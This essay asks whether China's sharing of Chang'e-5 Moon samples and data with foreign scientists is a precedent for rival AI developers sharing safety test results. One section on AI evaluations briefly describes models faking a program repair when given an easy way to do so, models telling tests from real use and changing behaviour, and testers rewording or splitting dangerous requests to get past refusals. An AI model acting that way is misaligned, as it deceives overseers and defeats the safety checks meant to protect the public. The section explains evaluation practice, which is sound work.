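# Lunar Sample Sharing as a Precedent for Sharing AI Safety Test Results Between Rivals

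## Returned Moon samples, AI safety tests and the argument that joins them

In lunar sample sharing, a country that has brought back rock and soil from the Moon lets scientists elsewhere study the material or laboratory measurements of it. The companies that build the most capable AI systems, and the governments that test them, must make a similar decision about how much to share of the test results that a competitor could use to make its own systems safer. In 2021, scientists from five countries published the age of rocks from a Chinese Moon mission, and one of the American scientists described the work in terms that make it sound like a precedent for sharing AI test results.

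### Sample return

A sample-return mission collects material from another body in the solar system, anything from boulders to specks of dust, and brings it back to Earth for laboratory study. *To See a World in a Grain of Sand* (Barnes and Davidson, 2025) puts the total so far at about 385 kilograms, from six bodies. Nearly all of that is Moon rock from the six American Apollo landings, which returned 2,196 samples weighing 382 kilograms, according to NASA's *Lunar Samples*.

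| Country | Missions (year of return) | Material |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Apollo 11, 12, 14, 15, 16 and 17 (1969–1972) | 382 kg from the Moon |
| United States | OSIRIS-REx (2023) | 121.6 g from the asteroid Bennu |
| Soviet Union | Luna 16, 20 and 24 (1970–1976) | 326 g from the Moon |
| Japan | Hayabusa (2010) | about 1 mg from the asteroid Itokawa |
| Japan | Hayabusa2 (2020) | 5.4 g from the asteroid Ryugu |
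| China | Chang'e-5 (2020) | 1.731 kg from the Moon's near side |
| China | Chang'e-6 (2024) | 1.935 kg from the Moon's far side |

The masses come from Barnes and Davidson, except the Apollo total, which is NASA's. The United States has also brought back comet dust and solar wind particles, in amounts under a milligram.

Chang'e-5 returned the first Moon samples in 44 years. Other missions are now under way to bring back material from elsewhere. China's Tianwen-2 probe took its first samples from the asteroid 2016HO3 on 5 December 2026, and they will probably reach Earth at the end of 2027, according to People's Daily Online's *China's Tianwen-2 probe conducts first asteroid sampling* (2026). Japan launched a spacecraft in October 2026 towards Phobos, the larger of the two moons of Mars. The five-year mission aims to return at least 10 grams of material, according to Xinhua's *Japan launches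 H3 rocket carrying Mars moon sample-return probe* (2026).

Ten grams, a spoonful or two, is worth five years because it can be studied in a laboratory on Earth. A spacecraft can carry only small, sturdy instruments, which engineers must choose long before launch. A laboratory on Earth has no such limits, and its staff can change their method once the first results come in. Laboratories can also study finer detail. According to Davidson and Barnes (2024) in *Eos*, instruments in orbit pick out features from centimetres to hundreds of metres across, whereas work on a physical sample runs from centimetres down to single atoms.

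Before 1969, researchers had three leading ideas about the Moon's origin: it formed alongside the Earth, a fast-spinning Earth threw it off, or the Earth's gravity captured it as it passed. The first Apollo rocks ruled out all three, and scientists eventually settled on a fourth, a collision between the young Earth and a body about the size of Mars. Researchers also believed for more than 35 years that the Moon was completely dry, until a team with better instruments later found traces of water in samples that NASA had kept since the Apollo years.

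The Chang'e-5 rocks mattered more narrowly, for dating planetary surfaces. Scientists estimate a surface's age by counting its impact craters, since older surfaces have had more time to collect them. A count alone only puts surfaces in order, and converting it to years requires dating rock from a surface whose craters have also been counted. Scientific American's *China's Moon Samples Could Revise Lunar Chronology* reported in 2021, shortly before the results came out, that scientists had no samples from between roughly three billion and one billion years ago. The Chang'e-5 rocks, at about two billion years old, fall inside that gap. Because researchers also use the lunar crater scale for Mars and Mercury, a date from one Chinese collection affects the ages that planetary scientists in every country use.

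### AI evaluations

An evaluation is a structured test of an AI system. It can measure what the system is able to do, what it tends to do, or what a determined user can get it to do despite its safeguards. It needs a set of tasks, a way to run the system on them and a rule for scoring the results. The systems discussed here are frontier AI systems, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

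Hacking contests are a simple test of ability because the problems have checkable solutions and an AI's results can be compared with those of human teams. In 2025 an AI agent finished in the top 5% of teams in a major hacking contest, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), a press release for an international assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

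A behavioural test gives the model a choice and records what it does. For example, a tester might ask the model to repair a faulty program, leave an easy way to fake a successful repair, and count how often the model fakes the repair. One weakness of these tests, which the AAP release also mentions, is that some models can now distinguish tests from real use and change their behaviour.

Testers check safeguards by acting as attackers. Developers train their models to refuse certain requests, such as one for instructions on making a nerve agent. The tester rewords the request, breaks it into innocent-looking pieces or invents a respectable reason for asking, and records how much effort it takes to get the model to comply, if it ever does. The strength of a model's safeguards is separate from its ability. A model that can't provide useful information about nerve agents poses little danger in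 that area even if its refusals are easy to bypass, while one that can provide a lot may be safe to release only because its refusals hold.

Developers run most of these tests themselves, usually before they release a model, and report them in a document called a system card. Governments also run tests, Britain through the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the United States through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both began as "AI safety institutes", public bodies whose purpose, according to *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), includes measuring the risks of advanced AI and improving the science of evaluation. China launched what it describes as its own counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, in February 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank. Chinese institutions also build their own tests. *Frontier AI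 Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites one called ForesightSafety Bench, from the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. Independent testers, such as the American nonprofit METR, depend on the access that a developer grants them or that any customer can buy.

An AI safety test produces an evaluation result, which may be a one-line verdict or may include scores, transcripts and a full description of the method. How much each of these reveals to a competitor is a separate question.

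### Where the precedent claim comes from

The lunar half of the comparison comes from an October 2021 press release by Washington University in St. Louis, *Chang'e-5 samples reveal key age of moon rocks*, which announced the dating of the rocks. In it, Brad Jolliff, a mineralogist at the university and a co-author of the study, listed the team members' countries (China, Australia, the United States, the United Kingdom and Sweden) and praised the Beijing laboratory that had made the measurements. Jolliff called the project "diplomacy by science" and "science done in the ideal way", with "free sharing of data and knowledge".

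US restrictions on working with China explain the use of the word "diplomacy." Since 2011, a funding rule called the Wolf Amendment has barred NASA from bilateral work with China without special authorization. The rule does not cover other American funders, such as the National Science Foundation, as Scientific American pointed out, so American scientists could still take part to some extent. But it was not routine for a paper about Chinese Moon rocks to have an American author.

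Jolliff's remarks, which were not about AI, are good evidence of how the collaboration felt to a participant but weaker evidence of its terms. Jolliff had worked with scientists at the Beijing laboratory for over 15 years, with the help of a standing agreement between Washington University and Shandong University, and the remarks appeared in a university press release, which was unlikely to include complaints about a partner. In the quoted remarks, Jolliff called the sharing of data and knowledge free, but did not say who could handle the rock, what China got in return, or whether the arrangement would survive a worse political climate.

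Nobody appears to have published a comparison between sharing lunar samples and sharing AI evaluation results. The nearest thing is a newspaper commentary by Zhong Sheng (2025), a pen name that the People's Daily, the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper, uses for its views on foreign affairs. *Advancing scientific and technological cooperation for greater good of humanity* welcomes China's decision to lend Chang'e-5 samples to foreign institutions, including two American universities, and argues that American work on AI-driven robots will depend on continued collaboration with China. The commentary calls for cooperation between the two countries but doesn't mention safety tests.

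Researchers looking for precedents for AI cooperation between rivals have mostly studied cases other than lunar samples, and nuclear safety is a common choice. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews this work, including a 2024 study by Ding of when the United States did and did not help the Soviet Union, Russia and China make their nuclear weapons safer. Ding found that more complex safety technologies required more trust and hands-on technical cooperation to transfer, because each side risked exposing sensitive information. Other researchers look to large shared facilities. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) names the particle physics laboratory CERN, the fusion reactor project ITER and the International Space Station, all of which brought geopolitical rivals together. Several countries paid for and built the space station, whereas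 China paid for the Chang'e-5 mission and collected the rocks itself, and foreign researchers joined afterwards to help study them. The Chang'e-5 arrangement is rather closer to the position of an AI developer with a finished model and a set of test results.

The lunar case might support sharing AI safety results between rivals, an idea that already has advocates who don't rely on that precedent. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) has proposed that the United States and China share, in a limited way, what they learn about emerging threats and about detecting and reducing dangerous AI capabilities. It argues that leading AI scientists in both countries do not yet know how to keep the technology safe as it grows more powerful, so improving safety on each side matters more than agreeing on common rules. But evaluations of whether a model could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear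 weapons involve information that bears on national security, and *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that a cooperating rival could obtain it.

### The comparison and the argument

The lunar case is relevant only if its parts correspond to those of an AI evaluation. The natural way to match them is as follows.

| Moon samples | AI systems |
|---|---|
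| The sample, which the China National Space Administration (CNSA) owns | The model, which its developer owns |
| A laboratory measurement, such as the dating of a rock fragment | An evaluation, such as a run through a set of hacking problems |
| The published dataset | The evaluation result |

The rows are easy to confuse. "China shared its Moon samples" is about sharing the material itself, which is the top row, while "developers should share their evaluations" is, on most readings, about sharing results, which is the bottom row. A developer that sends its test scores to a competitor has done the equivalent of publishing the ages of the rocks, not sending the rocks. An outside tester who wants to examine the model directly is asking for something much more like a loan of the sample.

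The match is not perfect in any row. A developer can copy a model exactly and as often as it likes, while CNSA has 1.731 kilograms of Chang'e-5 material and no way of making more. A rock is also the same age whoever measures it, and does not notice that it is in a laboratory. Still, the pairing is close enough to state the argument, which in its most direct form has four premises and a conclusion:

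1. China gave scientists from rival countries open access to what Chang'e-5 brought back.
2. China did so unilaterally.
3. The sharing was stable.
4. AI evaluation results resemble what China shared, in the respects that made the sharing stable.
5. So rivals, whether countries or companies, could share AI evaluation results in the same way.

Three of the terms need definitions, because their ordinary meanings are loose enough to make almost any version of the argument true. Open access means access for anyone, without selection or permission. A scientist who gets access through an approved application, by invitation or in exchange for something does not have open access. Sharing is unilateral when the giver does not require something comparable in return. Sharing is stable if it tends to continue when relations worsen, because each side still prefers it to stopping. A few years of sharing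 while relations are good would not be enough to show stability.

The first three premises are claims about history, and the record of who received what and on which terms can settle them. The fourth is harder to settle because it depends on why the lunar sharing lasted, not only on whether it did. If it lasted because the age of a rock is of no use to a rival's army or industry, evaluation results would have to be similarly harmless for the argument to hold. If it lasted because Chinese scientists gained expertise and co-authors that they wanted, a developer that shares its results would need to gain something similar. The same years of successful sharing could therefore support or undermine the conclusion, depending on the explanation.

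The conclusion is fairly modest, since "could" leaves open whether rivals will share their results and whether doing so would be wise. But it depends on all four premises, and each needs checking separately, starting with what the foreign scientists received.

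## Open access: what foreign scientists received from China

According to premise 1, China gave scientists from rival countries open access to what Chang'e-5 brought back. That could mean the lunar samples or laboratories' findings about them, and China made the two available on very different terms.

### Forms of access

At least six different arrangements go by the name of "sharing" when the thing shared is a sample from space.

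| Form of access | Who gets it | What they get |
|---|---|---|
| Open access | Anyone | Whatever the owner has released, without asking |
| Joint analysis in the owner's laboratory | Scientists whom a local team brings in | A part in the research, while the sample stays put |
| Loan after competition | Applicants whom the owner selects | The sample, for a fixed time and purpose |
| State gift | A government or institution that the owner favours | The sample, for good |
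| Exchange | Someone with comparable samples to offer | The sample, in return for one of theirs |
| Publication of data only | Anyone who can get hold of the publication | Measurements, but no rock |

Publishing data gives open access to the measurements but not to the sample. China has used all five narrower forms of sharing with Chang'e-5 material. *Moon Monday #201*, by the space writer Mehta, lists a swap with Russia and gifts to France and Italy. The joint studies and loans are described below.

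Open access to the rock would be close to impossible, because the supply is fixed, some tests destroy what they measure, and someone has to decide who gets each sample. Japan's space agency, JAXA, rations its asteroid samples too. Its *Announcement of Opportunity for Ryugu and Bennu Samples* (2025) put every request through peer review and offered successful applicants the material for one year. China's Moon rock fails a strict test of openness, but this is no particular criticism of China. China lent rock to a few recipients and published tables of measurements for everyone. This distinction matters for the comparison with AI, because readers who think China gave rock to anyone who asked will expect more of AI developers than readers who know this.

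### The 2021 study

*Age and composition of the youngest basalts on the Moon* (Che, Nemchin and colleagues, 2021), which dated the rocks, reports that the team applied to CNSA for a sample in May 2021, after the capsule had landed in December 2020. CNSA granted the request in July, the month it first distributed Chang'e-5 material. That first batch was about 17.5 grams, which CNSA divided into 21 lots for 13 Chinese organizations, according to China Daily's *Scientists get first samples from moon* (2021).

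CNSA prepared a polished resin disc containing two chips of basalt, each 3 to 4 millimetres across, and supplied it to the team. It lent the disc to the Beijing SHRIMP Center, part of the Chinese Academy of Geological Sciences, for one year, and could extend the loan by another year. (SHRIMP stands for "sensitive high resolution ion microprobe", the instrument that dated the basalt.) The borrower was a Chinese laboratory, and the instruments were all in China too: an electron microscope, a Raman spectrometer and the ion microprobe in Beijing, and an electron microprobe, which measures the chemistry of individual minerals, at the Shandong Institute of Geological Sciences in Jinan.

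Che and colleagues dated the samples using the decay of uranium into lead. One kind of uranium decays into lead-206 and another into lead-207, at different known rates, so the ratio of the two that has built up since a rock solidified gives its age. But a sample also contains lead that was already in the lava and lead from contamination on Earth. To separate these sources, they fired a narrow beam of oxygen ions at 50 spots, each about 7 thousandths of a millimetre wide, and compared the amounts of lead-206 and lead-207 with lead-204, which uranium does not produce. On a graph of these ratios, the measurements fall inside a triangle with one source of lead at each corner. The edge from the lava's original lead to the lead from decay is called an isochron, and the point where it reaches zero lead-204 gives the age. To find this line, they discarded contaminated measurements step by step until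 they had the steepest line that still fitted statistically.

The resulting age was 1,963 ± 57 million years. Almost all the precision comes from one chip, which gave 1,966 ± 59 million years by itself; the other gave 1,893 ± 280 million. Earlier crater counts had put the lava plain's age between 1.2 and 3.2 billion years, so the two small chips greatly narrowed the range.

The paper has 25 authors, 13 of them with posts outside China: five in the United States, four in Australia, three in Britain and one in Sweden. One of the 13, Alexander Nemchin, listed both Curtin University in Australia and the Beijing laboratory. The paper states who did what, so readers can count the foreign share of each task.

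| Task | Authors who took part | Of these, with a post outside China |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the application to CNSA | 25 | 13 |
| Designing the project | 10 | 8 |
| Collecting the data | 19 | 7 |
| Calculations, tables and figures | 9 | 7 |
| Writing the first draft | 8 | 8 |

The foreign scientists clearly made a substantial contribution. Everyone who wrote the first draft had a post abroad, and so did most of those who planned the work. Their share was smallest in collecting data, the only task that required the rock. The statement lists seven foreign data collectors, but not what they did or where they did it. Few foreigners could enter China in mid-2021 because of the pandemic, so most of them probably took part remotely. According to a news report in Science (2025), foreign co-authors on Chang'e-5 papers usually help interpret data that Chinese laboratories have produced. That is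 roughly what happened here, although it understates the foreign role in planning and writing.

Most of the listed funding was Chinese, from CNSA and the Ministry of Science and Technology. Two of the Manchester authors had British funding from the Science and Technology Facilities Council, the Royal Society and the Leverhulme Trust. The paper lists no American funder, although five of its authors worked at American universities. The lack of American funding is consistent with the Wolf Amendment's limits on NASA money, but the paper doesn't explain it.

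The paper came with six data files. Three contain the mineral chemistry, one the lead measurements and two the Raman spectra, which identify minerals from the way they scatter laser light. The lead file is detailed enough for an outside specialist to redo the dating and dispute it. For example, the ion microprobe became unstable during the session, so the team retuned it and corrected the measurements from before and after the retuning separately. The file includes every measurement of the reference glass used for those corrections, so readers can check whether they worked. The University of Manchester also hosts a free copy of the accepted manuscript.

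A sceptic could not, however, take new measurements. An old impact had left melted veins along one edge of the better-dated chip, and impacts can disturb the lead in a rock. Che and colleagues took no lead measurements in that part and found no compelling evidence of disturbance elsewhere. A geologist who wanted to check for disturbance by measuring a few more spots would have needed access to the disc, which was held in Beijing under contract.

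Premise 1 therefore holds for the data but not for the rock. Foreign scientists took part in the analysis because they belonged to a team that included a Chinese laboratory, which had more to do with professional acquaintance than with open access. Brad Jolliff's remark about free sharing was accurate, since it covered data and knowledge but not samples. Even the data became open only after the team had finished its own analysis and could publish it under its members' names. This damages the argument about AI less than it may seem to, because evaluation results correspond to the data, the part that was open. But the precedent is now much more ordinary, since it consists of scientists publishing their measurements along with their paper.

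### CNSA's rules

CNSA issued its regulations on lunar samples in January 2021, before it had distributed any. The regulations have nine chapters and 37 clauses, according to the National Astronomical Observatories of China, which stores the samples. Feng (2021) reported in *China releases regulations on management of Chang'e-5 lunar samples* that they divide the material into four classes. CNSA keeps two classes sealed, as a permanent store and its backup, and makes the other two available for research and public display. The regulations also provide for a public catalogue of the samples. They treat the samples and the results differently, encouraging joint international research on the samples and supporting international sharing of the results.

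Foreign scientists without a Chinese partner had to wait to apply for samples. Space agencies commonly give scientists from the country that collected the samples a priority period to study them before foreigners may apply, and Mehta gives CNSA's as two years. *China makes Chang'e 5 moon samples open to international researchers* (Jones, 2023) reported that CNSA published rules for foreign proposals in August 2023. CNSA began accepting applications that November, nearly three years after the landing. By August 2022, Chinese teams had already received 198 samples weighing 65.1 grams in total.

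That figure comes from *Progress in International Cooperation of China's Lunar and Deep Space Exploration*, a set of China National Space Administration (CNSA) slides for the United Nations that also explains the procedure. One CNSA centre organizes the review of applications, CNSA approves them and signs the agreements, and the National Astronomical Observatories hand out the samples and take them back. The slides describe the scheme as open to all interested countries and researchers. Any of them can apply, but approval is more likely for applicants who already have funding from a government, a space agency or an important international organization, have published on the method they propose, and have tried it on imitation lunar soil. A loan lasts up to a year and can be extended once, by up to six months, which is half the extension available to the Beijing laboratory in 2021.

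The China National Space Administration (CNSA) sets out the detailed conditions in its standard loan agreement, the *月球样品借用协议*. Only the person responsible for the loan and the team named in the application may use the sample. The responsible person must collect and return it at the borrowing institution's expense. The borrower must keep a complete video record of any test that will consume or destroy material, and must return everything at the end of the loan, including whatever is left after such tests. The borrower may not use the samples, or research based on them, for commercial activity. If the borrower returns the sample late, or loses, damages or contaminates it, CNSA can suspend the institution from borrowing for three years, ban it permanently or, in serious cases, take legal action. Either side can end a research loan on 30 days' notice without giving a reason.

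A curator of irreplaceable material might reasonably want most of these terms. Still, the agreement gives a borrower far less freedom than a downloaded data file gives its reader, and it does not require the borrower to publish measurements. The data from the 2021 study are open because the researchers released them with their paper, as is common in the field. A loan agreement like this one would not by itself have made the data open.

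### The loan round of 2023 to 2025

When CNSA closed its first call to foreign scientists at the end of December 2023, it had 24 applications from 11 countries and international organizations, for 71 sets of samples. These figures are in Zhao (2025), in *China opens lunar samples for research*. Experts reviewed the proposals, and CNSA interviewed the applicants, the Americans by video, according to the space journalist Leonard David. On 24 April 2025 it announced seven winners:

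- the Institut de Physique du Globe de Paris, in France
- the University of Cologne, in Germany
- Osaka University, in Japan
- the Space and Upper Atmosphere Research Commission, in Pakistan
- the Open University, in the United Kingdom
- Brown University and Stony Brook University, in the United States

Fewer than one in three applications succeeded, and more than four years had passed since the capsule landed. But the winners included institutions in the United States and some of its closest allies. Frédéric Moynier, who leads the Paris team, praised the process to Science as open and competitive. By "open", he presumably meant that anyone could apply.

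CNSA named the borrowers but did not say how much each received. The best-documented foreign loan is the 60 milligrams lent to the Open University, about the weight of three grains of rice. Chinese institutions have received much more.

| Recipient | Date | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese teams, first five batches | July 2021 to August 2022 | 65.1 g |
| Open University | 2025 | 60 mg |
| Zhejiang University | Approved by February 2026 | 800 mg, half of it from Chang'e-6 |
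| Institute of Geology and Geophysics, Chinese Academy of Sciences | August 2026 | 7.1 g, from a batch drawn from both missions |

The Zhejiang figure comes from the Hangzhou government's *Zhejiang University to receive Chang'e-5, Chang'e-6 lunar samples for research* (2026), and the last figure comes from *新一批月球科研样品发放，哪家单位拿到最多？* (Zhang and Lai, 2026), a Beijing newspaper report on the latest distribution. The institute in the bottom row received almost 120 times as much in one batch as the Open University borrowed. Small samples can still be useful, and the 2021 team dated a lava plain from two chips. The Open University planned to measure carbon, nitrogen, oxygen and noble gases in its 60 milligrams, partly to test the idea that the Moon formed in a giant collision. But a team with so little material has few chances to repeat a destructive test and can't easily change its plans halfway.

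Reports conflict on whether the two American universities ever got their samples. *China Daily*'s account of the April ceremony suggests that all seven institutions signed loan agreements there. *官宣!嫦娥五号任务月球样品将借给这些国家机构* (Fan and Deng, 2025) states more precisely that CNSA approved seven institutions and signed that day with five, from five countries. The two that did not sign were almost certainly the Americans, since the United States was the only country with two winners and *Science* reported a week later that Brown and Stony Brook were still working on final approval of their agreements. Timothy Glotch, who leads the Stony Brook team, told the *South China Morning Post* that university officials had to sign before CNSA could ship anything. He was relying on the university's own money, after NASA and CNSA had failed to agree on terms.

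However, a Space.com article, *China is sharing priceless moon samples with international partners*, describes Glotch as the only American scientist who "has received" a sample. The article is not very reliable on this point, since it also names Ethiopia and Russia among the countries receiving samples, and neither was on CNSA's list. It seems to treat being selected for a sample as having received one. Klotz's *China To Loan Lunar Sample To U.S. University* says only that Stony Brook has an agreement to receive a sample.

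Mehta, in *Lunar sample science updates straight from Hong Kong*, reported from a symposium in late 2025 that researchers from other countries were already analysing their samples, while the Americans faced access problems "from the American side itself". Brown and Stony Brook therefore probably had not received their samples by the end of 2025, and no later public report appears to show that they have.

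At Mehta's symposium, the other borrowers said, or at least implied to Mehta, that they expected to publish soon. It is unclear how much they have published since. A loan that began in spring 2025 and ran for the full 18 months would have ended in autumn 2026, so the laboratory work should be finished unless CNSA has made exceptions.

Joint research has continued alongside the loans. In April 2026, a Chinese-led team that included University of New Mexico researchers published a study of organic matter on lunar soil grains, according to *Chang'e mission samples reveal how exogenous organic matter evolves on the moon* (2026). So far, American scientists have had a better chance of working on Chang'e-5 material by joining a Chinese team than by applying for a loan.

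### Access to the Chang'e-6 samples

Chang'e-6 returned samples from the far side of the Moon in June 2024. That September, CNSA's vice administrator, Bian Zhigang, told the Chinese broadcaster CGTN that the agency planned to take applications from scientists around the world, and called this "our policy" (Sun, 2024). The first call for applications, two months later, was open only to Chinese institutions. Foreign scientists could join a Chinese team immediately, but under the two-year rule they could not apply on their own until June 2026.

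That date has passed, and CNSA does not appear to have announced a round of Chang'e-6 loans for foreign applicants. In August 2026 it distributed samples from both missions to 26 scientists at 19 institutions. The institutions that Zhang and Lai name are all Chinese, including one in Hong Kong. Lu (2026) reports in *Reaching for the stars, together* that China gave a Chang'e-6 sample to the United Nations Office in Vienna in September, but for permanent exhibition.

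On 3 June 2026 China handed the Russian Space Research Institute 1.5 grams of Chang'e-6 soil, 25 times the amount it lent the Open University. *China delivers first samples collected from far side of the moon* (Bela, 2026) reported that this was the first chance for foreign scientists to study the material. The institute received it under a Russian-Chinese agreement to study extraterrestrial matter together, not through an international competition.

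## Unilateral sharing: who gave samples and what came back

China shared unilaterally, in the sense of premise 2, if it did not require recipients to give anything comparable in return. Unilateral sharing can therefore still benefit the giver. Three other arrangements can look much the same to outsiders.

In a direct exchange, two owners agree on what each will hand over, even if one delivers years before the other. A giver may also demand nothing but expect a return later, perhaps because the recipient will one day have samples of its own. The giver then has a reason to stop if nothing comes. Or the giver may receive something other than samples, such as prestige or the work of foreign experts. Giving for prestige still counts as unilateral, since a good reputation is not comparable to lunar samples. But anyone who wants to copy the arrangement must also find a way to supply the prestige.

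AI developers could share test results in any of these ways. Sending results to a competitor on condition of getting the competitor's is an exchange. A company shares unilaterally if it publishes its results and gains only a reputation for candour, and it will probably continue only while that reputation is worth having.

### American loans and gifts

NASA's Apollo loans are the largest example of something close to unilateral sharing. An international team examined the rocks immediately after each mission, and NASA then distributed samples to "all qualified investigators" in many countries, according to Apollo in Real Time's *Lunar Sample Compendium*. The National Academies' *Previous Sample Return Missions and Other Collections* reports that NASA sends out about 1,900 samples a year for research and teaching, although that figure includes loans to American borrowers. Foreign and American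 borrowers sign the same kind of loan agreement, whose terms NASA was tightening in 2025, according to NASA's *Apollo Sample News*.

Hardly any of the countries whose scientists borrowed NASA's Moon rocks had samples of their own to offer. In return, foreign laboratories analyzed the rocks, presumably mostly at their own countries' expense, and published results that American scientists could use.

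Apollo material even reached the Beijing laboratory that later dated the Chang'e-5 rocks. In Global Times' *Wolf Amendment ‘like a wall standing between China and US’* (2025), Liu Dunyi, who co-led the 2021 dating study, recalled signing an agreement with Washington University in St. Louis in 2007 to date soil from Apollo 12 and 14. Americans had to be present while the samples were in China and take them home afterwards. Brad Jolliff of Washington University later co-authored the 2021 study. Nothing suggests that anyone had arranged this in 2007, but it is a fair example of a return that comes late and in a different form. In both cases the owner's side kept control of the rock.

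The American gift to China in 1978 was more political. On 22 May, Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, gave the Chinese leader Hua Guofeng a piece of Moon rock with a note in which Carter called it "symbolic of our joint quest for a better future". The official American record, published by the USC US-China Institute, shows that the conversation soon moved on to the Soviet Union and Taiwan. The rock weighed one gram, which was generous by NASA's standards. According to Apollo Explorer's *Where No Man Has Gone Before*, when headquarters had asked what it could give away, the director of the Houston centre offered 150 to 200 samples of a tenth of a gram each and only about ten of a full gram.

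China kept half of the gram and later displayed that half at the Beijing Planetarium. Beijing Review's *Studying the Moon* (2007) reports that more than 100 Chinese geologists and chemists studied the other half. They identified it as an Apollo 17 sample and worked out where on the Moon the astronauts had collected it.

The United States got no samples back, since China had none, but its relations with China improved. In an internal memo written three days after the meeting, Oksenberg (1978), a White House official who attended, judged that the trip had left "a substantially better relationship". But he credited Brzezinski's presentations and toasts, and above all the hopes the visit had raised of full diplomatic relations. We don't know how much the rock contributed.

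The one-gram gift may have done more for Chinese science. Ouyang Ziyuan, who helped organize the research, told Beijing Review that the only disappointment was that the rock was a gift, and that he hoped a Chinese spacecraft would one day bring some back. According to Asia Times, Ouyang became chief scientist of China's first lunar orbiter project and then chief consultant to Chang'e-5. The gift gave a future competitor's scientists some practice in studying lunar rock, though it would be too much to credit it with China's space programme.

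### Exchanges of samples

The United States and the Soviet Union exchanged lunar samples under a January 1971 agreement. George Low, NASA's acting administrator, negotiated for four days in Moscow with Mstislav Keldysh of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, and they agreed, among other things, to exchange samples their countries already had. According to NASA's *The Partnership*, the Soviets would have preferred more general statements, but the Americans pressed for specific commitments.

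The United States had about 56 kilograms of lunar samples from two landings, while the Soviet Union had 101 grams from one robotic probe, Luna 16. But Luna 16 had landed in a part of the Moon that no Apollo crew had visited, so American scientists could learn things from a few grams of its soil that they could not have learned from another kilogram of Apollo rock. NASA received about 11 grams from the Luna missions in the 1970s. The National Academies report that about 6 grams of this remain in their original condition.

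Some of the rest went to a laboratory at the California Institute of Technology that specialized in dating lunar rock. It received a 62-milligram basalt pebble and two pinches of soil from Luna 16, according to Caltech's *Souvenirs from Russia* (1976). The first Luna 20 material it received was mostly dust, which it dated as 3.9 billion years old. After more than a year of further negotiation, it got two fragments of 42.6 and 36.8 milligrams, which were almost completely destroyed in testing. The Soviet side got an analysis by one of the world's leading laboratories. It liked the Luna 16 results enough to translate and reprint them in a book with its own findings.

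In return, the Soviet Union received soil from Apollo 11 and 12. The United States was still benefiting from this exchange decades later. In July 2024, a Russian member of parliament asked Yury Borisov, then head of Russia's space agency, about the American Moon landings. Borisov replied that the Academy of Sciences had tested the American sample and confirmed that it was lunar soil, according to Interfax's *Russia received lunar soil sample from U.S., tests confirmed its origin* (2024). Sceptics could more easily have dismissed the same result from an allied laboratory.

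Japan and the United States made a more detailed bargain over asteroids. Under a November 2014 agreement, NASA would get 10% of what Japan's Hayabusa2 mission collected from the asteroid Ryugu, and JAXA would get 0.5% of what NASA's OSIRIS-REx collected from Bennu. The percentages differ so much because Hayabusa2 needed only 100 milligrams to count as a success, whereas OSIRIS-REx needed 60 grams. Both brought back far more, and the agencies exchanged similar amounts. According to JAXA's *Comparing pieces of our past*, Japan gave 0.54 grams of Ryugu in 2021 and received 0.66 grams of Bennu in 2024.

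The agreement also insured each agency against the failure of its own mission, because the other would still hand over the promised share of its samples. Spaceflight Now's *NASA, JAXA reach asteroid sample-sharing agreement* reported this before either spacecraft had reached its asteroid. NASA also helped with storing and handling the Ryugu samples, and tracked the Japanese spacecraft with its network of antennas. It promised Canada 4% of the Bennu sample, almost 5 grams, in exchange for a laser instrument on OSIRIS-REx.

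JAXA also needed the Bennu samples to interpret its own data. Its researchers want to use Ryugu as a chemical reference for the material from which the planets formed, which would be a mistake if Ryugu were an unusual asteroid. So JAXA planned to examine the Bennu grains under almost the same conditions it had used for Ryugu.

JAXA set aside more of its 5.4 grams of Ryugu material for applicants than for NASA. JAXA's *Hayabusa2 reporter briefing* (2021) allotted 15% to an international call for proposals, compared with the 10% JAXA owed NASA, and kept 60% for the future. JAXA thus traded samples with a partner that had something to give in return, and used a competition to choose among scientists who mostly offered research ideas.

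### China's gifts and its swap with Russia

China has handed over lunar samples to other governments and organizations on very different terms.

| Date | Recipient | Sample | What China received |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2022 | Russia | 1.5 g from Chang'e-5 | 1.5 g of Soviet lunar soil, in March 2023 |
| April 2023 | France | 1.5 g from Chang'e-5 | No samples |
| June 2026 | Russian Space Research Institute | 1.5 g from Chang'e-6 | No samples announced, but a joint research agreement |
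| September 2026 | United Nations, Vienna | A Chang'e-6 sample for display | No samples |

The details for 2022 and 2023 come from Xinhua's *China shares lunar samples with Russia, France* (2023), the June 2026 details from Bela, and the UN details from Xinhua's *China donates sample from far side of moon to UN in Vienna* (2026).

The 2022 transfer to Russia began as a gift during a visit by President Putin to China. Thirteen months later, President Xi visited Russia and came home with exactly the same weight of lunar soil. This may not have begun as a formal exchange, but the matching weights make it hard to call it anything else. The Russian soil came from Luna 16, according to Ling in *China’s lunar sample gifts to France, Russia have scientists over the moon*. China did well out of the exchange, since Russia gave up about 1.5% of everything Luna 16 had collected, while China gave up less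 than 0.1% of the Chang'e-5 material. Scientists at the Vernadsky Institute in Moscow, which keeps the Luna samples, have since published at least one study of Chang'e-5 soil, by Demidova, Lorenz and Badyukov.

China gave President Macron a gram of soil scooped from the Moon's surface and half a gram from below it, although France had no lunar samples to give in return. Moon Monday's *On NASA getting access to China's lunar samples, Artemis updates, and more* attributes the gift to decades of French-Chinese cooperation in space. That cooperation has brought China foreign instruments, including a French one that Chang'e-6 carried to the far side of the Moon in 2024 to study volatile compounds. The gift therefore went to a country that was already contributing to China's missions, though it would be a stretch to call it payment for the instrument, since France also wanted the instrument flown.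 Xi later gave the Italian president a gram for research, as Chik reported in the South China Morning Post.

The June 2026 transfer to Russia is harder to classify. Russian scientists will look for volatile compounds in the soil, which could help plan settlements on the Moon. The transfer agreement covers material from planets and other bodies as well as the Moon, so China may have reason to expect a share of whatever Russia brings back in future. China could wait a long time for this, because Russia's most recent lunar lander crashed in 2023. In the meantime, China gets Russian analysis and a partner for its lunar programme. The two countries have set up a joint centre to exchange lunar data and coordinate their next missions, according to Interfax.

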